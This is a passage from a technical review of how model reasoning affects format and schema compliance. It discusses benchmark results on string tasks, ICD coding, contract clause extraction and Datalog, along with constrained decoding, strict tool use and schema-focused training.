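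In their last experiment, they improved compliance by lengthening the chain, adding "Wait" at the end of the reasoning and repeating the rules just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. For this model, the distance between the rules and the answer seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning, though repeating the rules also emphasized them, which may have helped regardless of distance. The method helped Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B much less. Its soft accuracy rose by less than a point, while the share of problems it solved fell from 51.9% to 30.0%.

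In Qi's study, reminding the model of the JSON instruction did not help after long reasoning, but the model's errors were in its choice of function and arguments, not in the format.

### Rule-following in newer models

Tests of newer models no longer consistently show that reasoning makes them worse at following format rules. For simple rules in English, any remaining loss must be small, because these models rarely break them. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 321 English prompts from IFEval, and both obeyed every rule in about 95% of them. The scoring ignored minor formatting differences, so these figures are not directly comparable with results from stricter scoring.

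Less familiar rules are harder to follow. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* uses 58 kinds of rule that differ from those in common tests. Grok 4.3 has the top score, 83.3%, and a reasoning version of Grok 4.20 scores 82.9%. Reasoning doesn't prevent a high score, but a ranking of different models doesn't show whether these models would have done better without it.

Comparisons of the same model with and without thinking are more informative. In most recent ones, the model does better with thinking, including in CCTU for tool use and Hy-MultiTurn for long conversations.

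The main exception comes from *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing models in conversation. It includes Multi-IF, a test of rule-following over several turns and several languages. With thinking turned on, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 75.0% to 73.5%, which is within the margin of error. Qwen-3.6-27B's score fell from 67.2% to 51.5%, far too large a drop to be chance.

The token limit may account for some of this drop. With thinking on, each turn was limited to 4,096 tokens, including the chain of thought. Across all the tests in *UniDial-EvalKit*, Qwen's replies averaged about 2,050 tokens and Gemma's about 1,270, so Qwen was more likely to run out of tokens before finishing an answer. But Qwen also improved on five of the seven tests under the same limit, including a gain of almost 15 points on safety. Truncation could explain the loss only if it were unusually common in Multi-IF,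 perhaps because Qwen checks lists of rules at length. Counting the replies that hit the limit would show whether thinking made Qwen break the rules or only kept it from finishing its answers.

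## Extracting fields, assigning codes and editing strings

Many routine tasks have one short correct answer, such as a diagnosis code, a clause copied from a contract, or a yes or no. If long reasoning damages exact output in general, the damage should be easy to see in these tasks, because they need no tools and leave little room for commentary. When the same model was tested with thinking on and off, thinking helped in some tests and hurt in others, mostly by making the content of the answer wrong. The clearest damage to format came in a test where thinking improved the content.

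### Yes-or-no questions about strings

*SyntaxBench* tests operations that a few lines of code do perfectly, such as counting the characters in a word or finding the longest string in a list. The model returns a JSON object with a single field. The prompt includes zero, one or four worked examples.

Thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy most on palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. On 800 strings, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 81.9% with one example and from 95.2% to 88.6% with four. Without examples, however, thinking raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%.

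Every reply was readable, so these are content errors, and with four examples nearly all of them were missed palindromes. The model recognised 363 of the 400 palindromes without thinking and only 309 with it, while its score on the other 400 strings rose from 399 to 400. The published odds ratio of 27.5 implies that thinking changed 55 answers from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, a split far too uneven to be chance.

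Oddly, thinking helped only when the prompt had no examples. Each example gives the answer immediately after the question, which may have led the model to think less before replying. Comparing chain lengths with and without examples would test this. Until someone does, it makes sense to try prompts both with and without their examples when thinking is turned on.

Thinking seemed to make almost no difference to Gemma4-31B, but it may not have been thinking. The log shows zero thinking tokens, and with four examples its scores on four of the six tasks were identical in both modes. (The log also shows zeros for GPT-OSS-20B, which always reasons, so the fault may be in the log.)

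DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, found the longest string 99.8% of the time and correctly judged whether a string contained a given letter 99.4% of the time. It scored only 85.0% on palindromes, but 14.8% of its replies failed with an error, so almost all the rest were right. These scores don't show that thinking helped, because the model has no real non-thinking mode, and its "non-thinking" run only stopped recording the reasoning. That run also had a quarter of the token limit, which may be why 38% of its replies were unusable.

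In one task that resembles field extraction, the model receives a document of several hundred words and two character positions, and must return the text between them. Qwen3.6-27B got none right in either mode, and the best model got 6.75% right with four examples. An application that needs positions should have the model quote the text and use ordinary code to find its position.

### Codes for German tumour diagnoses

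*Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues, 2025) tested models on short German descriptions of tumours from a hospital's records. The models had to return the matching code from ICD-10, the standard catalogue of diseases, or the code for the tumour's location from ICD-O, a related catalogue for cancers. For example, a carcinoma in the middle lobe of the lung has the ICD-10 code C34.2, where C34 is the lung category and the last digit gives the lobe.

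With thinking on, three Qwen3 models often gave fewer exactly correct codes, although they chose the right three-character category slightly more often. Both measures exclude malformed codes, so the drop came from codes that were well-formed but wrong. Thinking lowered the share of malformed ICD-O codes from 22% to 18% for Qwen3-32B but raised the share of malformed codes in some other cases. Answers also took more than 100 times as long with thinking on, at 7.9 to 37 seconds per question instead of 0.05 to 0.19.

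The drop in accuracy is weak evidence that thinking itself did harm. Because thinking was slow, Lenz and colleagues tested it on only a tenth of the data, or roughly 200 of the 2,024 descriptions. Without thinking, the models got between 7% and 17% of ICD-10 codes exactly right, so a change of a few percentage points may come from a handful of diagnoses. The models also picked tokens partly at random with thinking on, instead of always choosing the most probable token as they did with thinking off.

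The models mainly lacked knowledge of the catalogue, which reasoning can't supply. Training Qwen3-8B on questions and answers made from public catalogues raised its exact ICD-10 accuracy from 6.7% to 42.5%, and the trained model answered without thinking. Some descriptions also lacked the facts needed to choose a code. "Tumour of the right kidney" fits three codes, depending on whether the tumour is malignant, benign or uncertain. Reviewers checked 100 descriptions and found that only 70 contained enough information for an exact ICD-10 code.

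These models had to recall the codes from memory, so the results may not apply to tasks where the prompt lists the allowed codes, because reasoning could help the model compare them.

### Clauses copied from contracts

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked models 4,128 questions about 102 commercial contracts, such as "What is the renewal term?" They had to return only the relevant sentences, or "no related clause" if there were none. About 30% of the questions had a relevant clause.

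An answer counts as correct if it covers the whole reference passage, or if it correctly reports that there is no clause. Precision is the share of the model's quotations that were correct, leaving out incomplete quotations, and recall is the share of existing clauses that it quoted in full. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A separate overlap score is calculated only where a clause exists. It is the number of words shared by the answer and the reference divided by the number of words in either, so missing or extra text lowers the score. The last two columns show how often the model wrongly reported that there was no clause.

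| Version of Qwen3 | F1, thinking off | F1, thinking on | Overlap, off | Overlap, on | Clause missed, off | Clause missed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.411 | 0.075 | 0.337 | 0.300 | 21.1% | 19.8% |
| 8B | 0.530 | 0.540 | 0.340 | 0.391 | 24.8% | 11.0% |
| 8B, compressed to 8 bits | 0.491 | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.399 | 28.5% | 10.5% |
| 8B, compressed to 4 bits | 0.475 | 0.187 | 0.303 | 0.374 | 30.6% | 12.5% |
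| 14B | 0.473 | 0.387 | 0.400 | 0.421 | 17.4% | 11.7% |

Thinking lowered F1 in four of the five versions and raised overlap in four. The paper's text says F1 fell for the ordinary 8B model, but the table shows a slight rise.

The paper suggests that thinking led models to over-explain or include irrelevant clauses. That doesn't fit the 14B model well, because extra text would lower the overlap score but would not stop a quotation from covering the whole clause. The paper also reports F2, which is F1 with more weight on recall, so precision and recall can be calculated from the two scores. For the 14B model, the share of clauses quoted in full fell from about 39% to 31%. Since the model also missed fewer clauses entirely, the share of incomplete or wrong quotations must have risen from about 44% to 58%. Thinking apparently helped the model find something relevant but led it to trim or reword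 the text.

The 4B model's F1 fell sharply while its overlap fell only slightly. If the scoring requires an exact match, small copying errors might also explain this. Rewording a quotation from a contract is a content error even when the meaning stays the same, and a program can catch it by checking that each quotation appears in the original.

With thinking, the ordinary 8B model quoted about 50% of clauses in full, up from 41%. But it also returned a clause for about 420 questions that had no matching clause, up from about 180, which cancelled most of the gain. As with the requests that no tool could satisfy, thinking made the model more likely to answer when it should have declined.

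Compression did little damage on its own but a great deal when combined with thinking, perhaps because small compression errors build up over a long chain. Tests should therefore use the same compressed version that the application will run, because results for the original model could be misleading.

### Programs that fail to compile

*DATALOGBENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write programs in Datalog, a language for logical queries over tables of facts. Many programs can solve a task, but each task has only one correct result and the compiler is strict about form. The study ran DeepSeek V4 Flash three times on 136 tasks in each mode.

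| Share of programs | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the compiler | 67.9% | 60.0% |
| Correct as written | 43.4% | 45.3% |
| Correct after adding missing declarations | 43.4% | 57.1% |

The last row separates form from content. A Datalog program often defines helper relations, such as a list of every pair of connected places built from a list of direct roads. The compiler used in the study rejects any program that doesn't declare each helper relation and its data types. The study added missing declarations automatically without changing the programs' rules.

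This repair made about 16 more of the 136 programs correct with thinking on, and none with thinking off. Thinking therefore made the format worse and the logic better. The two effects nearly cancelled out in the raw score, which rose by 1.9 points, no more than the variation between runs. The same pattern appeared when the prompt also described each relation in words.

The prompt's instruction to output "only final Datalog rules" may have contributed to the problem, since a model that reasoned about it could have taken it to exclude declarations. Thinking may also have led the model to define more helper relations, each of which needs a declaration. Both explanations are guesses. The thinking runs used low effort, so the effect of longer reasoning is unknown.

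Turning thinking off would let more programs compile but lose the better logic. Adding the missing declarations automatically would preserve that logic. Letting the model see the compiler's errors might also work. In *DatalogBench*, two coding agents built on other models received such feedback, and more than 99% of their programs compiled.

### When the direct answer is nearly always right

*SyntaxBench* attributes Qwen3.6-27B's losses to variation in surface format, which reasoning adds and which "distorts more than it helps" when a model already does a task almost perfectly. There is sound arithmetic behind part of this idea. Let p be the share of answers that are right without thinking, g the share of wrong answers that thinking repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils:

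change in accuracy = (1 − p) × g − p × h

If a model is right 98% of the time, fixing half of its errors raises its accuracy by one percentage point. Turning just over 1% of its right answers into wrong ones cancels that gain.

But the palindrome results don't depend on this imbalance. With four examples, thinking corrected two of 38 wrong answers (5%) and made 55 of 762 right answers wrong (7%). At those rates, it would have lowered accuracy for any model that was right more than about 42% of the time. Format variation is also unlikely to be the cause, since every reply was readable and almost all the new errors were changes from "yes" to "no".

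*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) provides a further counterexample, using questions that take several steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. In the easiest test, the model received the steps with their answers and had to list which steps depended on which. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B gave exactly the right list for 96.1% of 2,417 questions. Thinking raised this to 97.6%, or about 36 more questions. The model's most common error, linking an early step straight to the final question, fell from 3.2% to 1.8%, so the gain was mainly in content.

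In a harder test, the model also had to answer each step. With thinking, the word overlap between its answers and the reference answers rose from 0.419 to 0.579. Some of that gain may come from more concise wording, because extra words lower the score. Thinking raised all nine scores that Liu, Fu and Wu report for this model.

This table is sorted by the score without thinking, so if high accuracy without thinking made thinking harmful, the losses should be concentrated at the top. The *SyntaxBench* rows use four examples unless marked otherwise. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another.

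| Model and task | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, letter in a string | 98.1% | 99.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, counting characters | 98.0% | 100.0% | +2.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, longest string | 97.5% | 96.5% | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, links between steps | 96.1% | 97.6% | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, palindromes | 95.2% | 88.6% | −6.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, palindromes, no examples | 91.9% | 95.5% | +3.6 |
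| Qwen3.6-27B, palindromes, one example | 89.9% | 81.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, contract clauses (F1 × 100) | 53.0 | 54.0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, contract clauses (F1 × 100) | 47.3 | 38.7 | −8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Datalog | 43.4% | 45.3% | +1.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, edit distance | 32.8% | 29.8% | −3.0 |

The losses from thinking were not concentrated in tasks where direct answers already scored well. Three of the four tasks with the highest direct scores improved slightly, and one of the largest losses came from a model that scored below 50 without thinking. The tumour codes fit even less well with the idea that thinking hurts mainly when direct answers are already good, because the direct answers there were usually wrong and thinking often lowered accuracy further.

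When a model already answers accurately without thinking, thinking can't improve its accuracy much. On the letter task, even perfect answers would have added less than two points. That can be reason enough to leave thinking off when it would make each answer take much longer, but high accuracy without thinking doesn't predict that thinking will do harm.

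## Enforcing the schema while the model writes

The automatic repair of the Datalog programs showed that an application can keep its output in the required format without giving up the model's reasoning. Constrained decoding acts earlier, by preventing the model from writing invalid output.

### How the mask works

Before generation begins, the server turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point in the output. After every token, it updates its position in the grammar and works out which tokens are allowed. The model still computes a score for every token it knows, but the server masks the forbidden ones, which means that it sets their probability to zero. With z_v for the model's score for token v and A for the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is:

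p′(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_{u in A} exp(z_u) if v is in A, and 0 otherwise

This amounts to dividing each allowed token's original probability by the total for all allowed tokens. Suppose the restaurant's model has written this much of a call:

```json
{"name": "book_table", "arguments": {"party_size": 4, "
```

The last quotation mark opens a field name. The probabilities below are invented, and the example treats each name as one token.

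| Next token | Before the mask | Allowed | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `seating` | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| `day` | 0.36 | Yes | 0.90 |
| `time` | 0.04 | Yes | 0.10 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | No | 0 |

Without the mask, the model would most likely have invented a seating field, but now it has to continue with `day` or `time`. Once all three fields are in place, the grammar allows only closing brackets, so the model can't add the seating field at the end either.

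### Errors that fit the grammar

The mask doesn't prevent content errors, such as a table for breakfast or a place on the waiting list. A grammar can even force a content error when the schema requires a time the customer never mentioned, because the model must write one to finish the call.

Services enforce most, but not all, of a schema. When Anthropic launched this feature for its Claude models, it promised responses that "always match" the schema (*Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025). Its current documentation, *Structured outputs*, lists exceptions. A refusal may not fit the schema, a reply that reaches the token limit may be incomplete, and a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalisation. An application that assigns codes from a list should therefore ignore capitalisation when it checks them.

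Anthropic's grammars also don't enforce minimum or maximum values for numbers, or limits on text length. They would have prevented the code fences that Verma found around JSON, but not the overlong fields that many of those fences hid. When the range of numbers is small, the schema can list each permitted value instead, as an example in Anthropic's *Strict tool use* does for 1 to 10 passengers. The restaurant could do the same for its party sizes.

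Strict tool use is Anthropic's name for constrained decoding of function calls. A developer turns it on separately for each tool, and the model can then use only real tool names and arguments that fit the schema. A request can include at most 20 strict tools, so if an assistant has hundreds of tools, they can't all be strict at once.

### Starting after the thinking ends

A grammar for a JSON record allows only an opening brace at the start. If the server applied it from the first token, it would block the marker that opens the thinking block, and the model would have to answer without reasoning first. The output would still be valid JSON, so the developer might not notice that the reasoning was missing. The server therefore has to leave the thinking unconstrained and start the grammar when the answer begins. Anthropic does this by excluding thinking from the grammar and resetting the grammar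 between sections of the response.

Anyone who runs an open model can check for this problem by comparing the number of thinking tokens with enforcement on and off. If enforcement brings the number close to zero, the grammar is probably starting too early.

Even when the grammar starts at the right point, long thinking can leave the output invalid. On Claude, thinking and the answer share one token limit, so generation may stop before the model has closed every bracket the grammar requires.

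### Forced calls and thinking

Strict mode controls the form of a tool call but doesn't ensure that the model makes one. A separate setting forces a call, but it works alongside thinking only on some models, according to Anthropic's *Thinking* and *Define tools*.

| Claude model and setting | Result of forcing a call |
|---|---|
| Models with a manually set thinking budget, such as Opus 4.5 | The service returns an error |
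| Models that decide for themselves how much to think, such as Opus 5, Fable 5 and Haiku 5.5 | The model makes the call without thinking first |
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | The service returns an error, whatever the thinking setting |

So no Claude model thinks before a forced call. Anthropic writes that starting directly with the call should not reduce performance. That may be true when the arguments are easy to find in the request, but it is doubtful when they must be calculated, as DeepSeek V4 Flash's failure in the stock-tracking test showed.

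For the newest models, Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends leaving tool choice on automatic, naming the tool in the prompt and turning on strict mode. The model can then think first, and any call it makes will match the schema, but it may not call the tool at all.

Some applications force the model to call a tool only to get JSON back. *The model that wouldn't be forced*, on the software blog PHP Boy Scout (2026), describes one that made Claude call `submit_response` so that the arguments would arrive in the required shape. The application never ran the tool. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rejected the forced call. Letting the model choose whether to call the tool worked in both of the developer's trials, but the developer chose to constrain the reply itself, which doesn't depend on a tool call.

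Turning thinking off can also cause format problems. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 without thinking occasionally writes a tool call as plain text, which the application would not recognise. Haiku 5.5 without thinking can skip a necessary tool call if the developer has also requested JSON output. Anthropic doesn't give rates for either problem.

### Forcing the function name

Qi's function-calling study included a partial form of enforcement. The two Qwen2.5 models reasoned freely, and Qi's script then supplied the opening of the JSON up to the function name. For each candidate function f, made up of tokens f_1, f_2 and so on, the script calculated:

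score(f) = Σ_i log p(f_i | everything before f_i)

It inserted the name with the highest score, and the model wrote the arguments without any constraint.

| Reasoning budget, in tokens | 1.5B, free | 1.5B, name forced | 7B, free | 7B, name forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 47.5% | 40.5% | 58.5% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 62.5% | 82.5% | 63.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 58.0% | 18.0% | 33.5% |

Forcing the models to name an available function made it impossible for them to call a nonexistent one. After 256 tokens of reasoning, neither model chose the wrong function, so all the remaining errors were in the arguments. The larger model made far more of these errors than the smaller one.

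Forcing the function name prevented most of the 1.5B model's loss from long reasoning. Its score fell 4.5 points instead of 39 when reasoning increased from 32 to 256 tokens, and it was higher with 256 tokens than with none. The 7B model's score still fell 30 points, which no check on function names could have prevented.

Wrong choices disappeared completely with forcing, which is odd because the 1.5B model made many of them without it. The model always wrote its most probable token, so limiting it to real names should have left most of those errors in place. Perhaps the fixed opening also returned the model to the request after its text had drifted off topic. That would fit the suspicion that run-on text, rather than bad reasoning, caused much of the collapse.

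Forcing the function name also lowered the 7B model's accuracy by 19 points at 32 tokens, although the model almost never chose the wrong function on its own. Qi attributes the drop to the script inserting the opening as fixed text instead of letting the model generate it. But the same tokens would lead to the same predictions whether the script or the model wrote them, so a likelier cause is that the inserted text was split into tokens or laid out differently from what the model would have written.

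In the published examples, the model followed the forced name with prose or an imaginary user's request instead of arguments. A complete grammar would have blocked such text, so this experiment probably overstates the harm that full enforcement would do. (Full enforcement can have an accuracy cost too, which depends partly on where the model does its reasoning.)

Qi also found a way to keep models from calling nonexistent functions without enforcement. The prompt ended with "Function:", so the model had to begin its reasoning with a name and then list the main arguments. Neither model called a nonexistent function in 200 requests, and the 7B model scored 83.0%. Unlike a grammar, a prompt can't guarantee this, and 200 requests are too few to rule out an error rate of 1%.

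### Invented fields in Claude's edits

In July 2026, Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, described a case in which newer models followed a schema less well than older ones. Ronacher was investigating a problem in Pi, a program that lets a model edit code. Pi's edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with the old text and the new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added a field that the schema did not contain:

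```json
{"oldText": "...", "newText": "...", "requireUnique": true}
```

Other invented fields included `matchCase`, `notes`, `cost` and `oldText2`. Older Claude models did not invent fields. The invalid calls that Ronacher inspected violated the schema, but their old and new text were exactly right. Pi rejected each call and prompted the model to try again.

Ronacher could not reproduce the problem with a fresh request to edit a file. It appeared only in some long sessions in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a fault. When Ronacher continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the earlier thinking blocks halved the failure rate, and turning on strict mode ended the failures.

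Ronacher's main hypothesis is that the problem comes from training. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding program, has a simpler edit tool that takes an old string, a new string and an optional flag. It also repairs many malformed calls, for instance by discarding unknown fields. If Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code or something like it, a call with a stray field would still have completed the edit and been rewarded, so the models would have had little pressure to stop adding such fields. They would also have learned a different tool schema.

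This hypothesis fits the difference between older and newer models. It also fits some of the invented fields, since `requireUnique` and `matchCase` look like optional flags. But it doesn't explain why fresh requests worked, and Anthropic has not published the details of this training.

Removing the thinking blocks eliminated about half of the failures, which suggests that reasoning contributed. However, those blocks came from earlier steps in the session, and removing them also shortened the prompt, so removing the same amount of other text might have helped just as much. The two explanations are compatible, because training could have created the habit and a long history full of reasoning could have triggered it. Running the same session with thinking off, and again with other text removed instead, would help to separate them. The success of strict mode supports neither explanation, because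 a grammar blocks extra fields whatever their cause.

All of these rates come from one user's session, and their reliability depends on the number of runs. If Ronacher had made 50 runs with the thinking blocks and 50 without, a drop from 10 failures to five could easily be chance. With 200 runs of each, a drop from 40 to 20 would be hard to dismiss as chance.

Anthropic says that keeping earlier thinking blocks has "no negative effect on model performance". Ronacher's result is slight evidence against this for schema compliance. But applications can't just delete the blocks, because Anthropic requires them to return the blocks unchanged during a series of tool calls. Strict mode is more practical and worked better.

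### Training on schema validity

Models may learn bad habits from training that tolerates invalid output, so rewarding valid output during training should reduce them. In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 real JSON schemas and used most of them to train two small Llama models. The model wrote several outputs for each schema, and a validator scored each output by the share of its tokens that were correct, so invalid outputs could still receive partial credit.

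The table shows the percentage of outputs that passed every check on schemas the models had not trained on.

| Test | Llama 3.1-8B before | Llama 3.1-8B after | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex schemas | 64.3% | 90.5% | 84.5% |
| Rules stated in words, such as a password policy | 33.1% | 78.7% | 61.6% |
| Text with awkward special characters | 12.0% | 69.9% | 37.1% |
| Overall | 36.5% | 79.7% | 61.1% |

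A fifth of the trained model's outputs still failed, so training can't replace enforcement where every output has to be valid. But training can teach rules that a grammar doesn't contain. For example, a schema may describe a password policy only in words, and a grammar that only requires a string would accept passwords that break the policy.

The skill carried over to function calls, at least in the larger model. On the live part of the Berkeley leaderboard, Llama 3.1-8B scored 53.6% with its usual call format before training and 70.1% in JSON afterwards. The smaller model, Llama 3.2-3B, scored 57.0% after this training, compared with 64.1% after ordinary training on example outputs. The training also lowered the larger model's score on school mathematics with answers in JSON, from 95.9% to 90.9%.

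In a shorter experiment on the smaller model, Lu and colleagues tested whether reasoning about the structure helps. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward raised the share of valid outputs from 28.5% to 31.2%. When they also trained the model to explain its reasoning in a comment before each field, the share reached 44.9%. Reasoning improved the format here, perhaps because it was about the format and came immediately before the relevant field. The validator ignored the comments, but standard JSON doesn't allow them, so an application would have to remove them before parsing.

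## Reasoning before, inside or apart from the formatted answer

Lu and colleagues trained a model to write a comment before each field, which puts its reasoning inside the formatted output. A model can also reason before that output begins, or in a separate call. Most studies that compare these layouts measure how much a required format harms reasoning, not whether long reasoning harms the format. These studies still matter for structured tasks, because a model with no room to reason can produce valid JSON with wrong values.

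### Four layouts for one booking

| Layout | What the model writes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in a schema field | One JSON object that starts with a `reasoning` field | The model has to reason while keeping the JSON valid |
| Separate thinking span | Free text in a thinking block, then the JSON | The thinking may use up the token limit |
| Second call for formatting | A free-text answer, which a second call turns into JSON | The second call costs time and may change the answer |
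| No reasoning | Only the booking fields | The model has to get each value right as it writes it |

If the reasoning goes in a schema field, the order of the fields matters because a model writes its tokens in sequence. When `reasoning` comes after `time`, the model can only use it to justify a time it has already chosen.

### Answers that came before the reasoning

The claim that a required format makes models reason worse goes back largely to Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They tested five models of that time on three reasoning and four classification tasks, with separate output fields for the reasoning and the answer.

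On a reasoning task that requires joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 56.7% in plain text, 25.2% when the prompt specified a JSON schema, and 1.8% in JSON mode, a setting that ensures valid JSON. In JSON mode, every reply put the answer before the reasoning, so the 1.8% measures how well the model did without reasoning first, not how well it reasons in JSON.

Parse failures may also explain why Claude 3 Haiku's score on school mathematics fell from 86.5% in text to 23.4% with a JSON schema, since about 60% of its JSON replies could not be parsed. Tam and colleagues argue that parse failures are not the main cause of the gaps in general. Their claim holds for Llama 3 8B on the last-letter task, where accuracy fell from 70.1% to 28.0% even though almost every reply could be parsed.

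In classification, the format often helped. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to pick one of 49 diagnoses, it scored 41.6% in text, 60.3% with JSON instructions and 84.9% in JSON mode. This is the task in the study most like assigning a code from a fixed list. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helped by narrowing the possible answers, but by their own description it only ensures valid JSON and does not limit which answers the model can give.

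The prompts may also have differed in more than format. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a critic, Kurt, who found in new experiments on the same datasets that structured output improved results. Kurt attributed the original finding to prompts that were not comparable.

### The format tax in open models

Lee and colleagues measured this more carefully in April 2026, with ten models and four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). The reasoning tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. Each format had a place for the reasoning, followed by one for the answer. They counted a correct answer even if the format was broken.

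In the six open models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the loss therefore came from the prompt.

A loss of 1.6 points may be acceptable in an application, because constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, and a program can't use a correct answer it can't parse. The loss is sometimes larger, though. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often lowered the performance of instruction-tuned models on generation tasks. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML on GPT-5.4 nano, its mathematics score fell by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. Enforcing JSON did not lower its score.

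The format seems to do some of its harm by changing how much the model writes. In 71% of cases, the structured reply was shorter than the free-text reply to the same question, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often when the length changed most, in either direction. (Some answers would have changed anyway, because the models picked tokens partly at random.)

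The next table compares the layouts for two Qwen3 models answering in JSON without constrained decoding. Each score is an average over three versions of the prompt, calculated from the paper's full results.

| Model and task | Free text, thinking off | Reasoning field, thinking off | Second call, thinking off | JSON, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 84% | 75% | 84% | 94% |
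| Qwen3-8B, science | 41% | 33% | 48% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | 63% | 55% | 68% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B, mathematics | 84% | 78% | 87% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B, science | 52% | 45% | 53% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B, logic | 65% | 58% | 65% | 79% |

The last column reflects two benefits of thinking. It helps with hard problems in any format, and it raised Qwen3-8B's free-text mathematics score from 84% to 92%. It also removed the format tax: with thinking on, both models did at least as well in JSON as in free text. The thinking hardly changed with the format. Its length depended mainly on the question, and in every model no more than 3% of its sentences mentioned formatting.

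Across all six open models, thinking significantly improved scores in 43 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and lowered them in 11. Eight of those 11 were on the logic puzzles, where the cause may be truncation, since each reply was limited to 8,192 tokens. Thinking lowered Olmo 3 7B's puzzle score from 69.3% to 51.7% even in free text, so the format can't have caused that loss.

### What a second call can change

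A second call was safer than thinking. It significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and made only two worse, but it used roughly twice as many tokens.

The reformatted answer sometimes scored higher than the free-text answer it started from. Qwen3-8B, for example, rose from 41% to 48% on science questions. Reformatting alone could not correct a wrong answer, but the second call in this study also included the original question, so the model could reconsider its answer, or give one if the first reply had ended without it. Some of the gain may also have come from answers that were easier for the scoring program to find.

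Developers can withhold the question from the second call. In *Generate Object with a Reasoning Model*, a guide from an older version of the AI SDK programming toolkit, DeepSeek's reasoning model answers freely and the smaller GPT-4o-mini extracts the fields from its text. Without the question, the smaller model is less likely to produce its own answer, but it also can't recover details the first reply left out. If the restaurant's first reply omitted the day, the second model would have to invent one.

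### Why Haiku 4.5 pays the tax in only one study

Newer commercial models mostly did not score lower when asked for a specific format. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.2 points higher with a format request than in free text, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano also gained slightly. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points.

Two months later, Fan reported that the same Haiku model's accuracy on 100 hard competition problems fell from 88.7% in free text to 52.5% in JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in both formats.

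The studies used very different schemas and token limits. Lee and colleagues' schema had two fields, with room for 8,192 tokens. Fan's instructions ran to 1,774 characters. The model had to restate the problem, classify it, list every known value with its unit and role, name likely pitfalls, check each step and describe another way to verify the answer, all within 2,048 tokens. Fan then raised the limit:

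| Haiku 4.5, output and token limit | Replies cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| Full JSON schema, 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| Full JSON schema, 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| Full JSON schema, 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

The higher limit recovered 31.5 of the 36.2 lost points, so most of the apparent harm from JSON was due to truncation. The remaining 4.7 points may not be due to JSON either, because a prose version of the same long instructions also lowered the score, to 80.7%. In a separate batch, Haiku scored 90.3% with a small schema that had only a reasoning field and an answer field, and 86.0% in free text. In both studies, then, a small schema did not lower Haiku's score.

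Haiku was more likely to hit the limit than Sonnet because it writes much more. On the 77 problems that both models solved in free text, Haiku used a median of 665 tokens and Sonnet used a median of 94.

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.3% to 34.3% with the full schema even though no reply was cut off, and quadrupling the length limit barely helped. In the separate batch, its accuracy was 59.0% in free text, 58.3% with the light schema, 47.1% with a medium one and 36.3% with the full one. With a model like this, it makes sense to drop any field the program doesn't need.

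Reruns make Sonnet's apparent immunity to format problems less certain. When Fan reran the full schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch, while its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service, but a change that affects only the longest schema is still a format problem for anyone using the service at the time.

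### Formatting afterwards

Fan also tried a middle option between a thinking span and a second call, in which the model solved the problem in ordinary text and then rewrote its solution as JSON in the same reply. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, recovering about 80% of its loss from the free-text score of 89.0%. GPT-4o-mini recovered about 87% of its loss.

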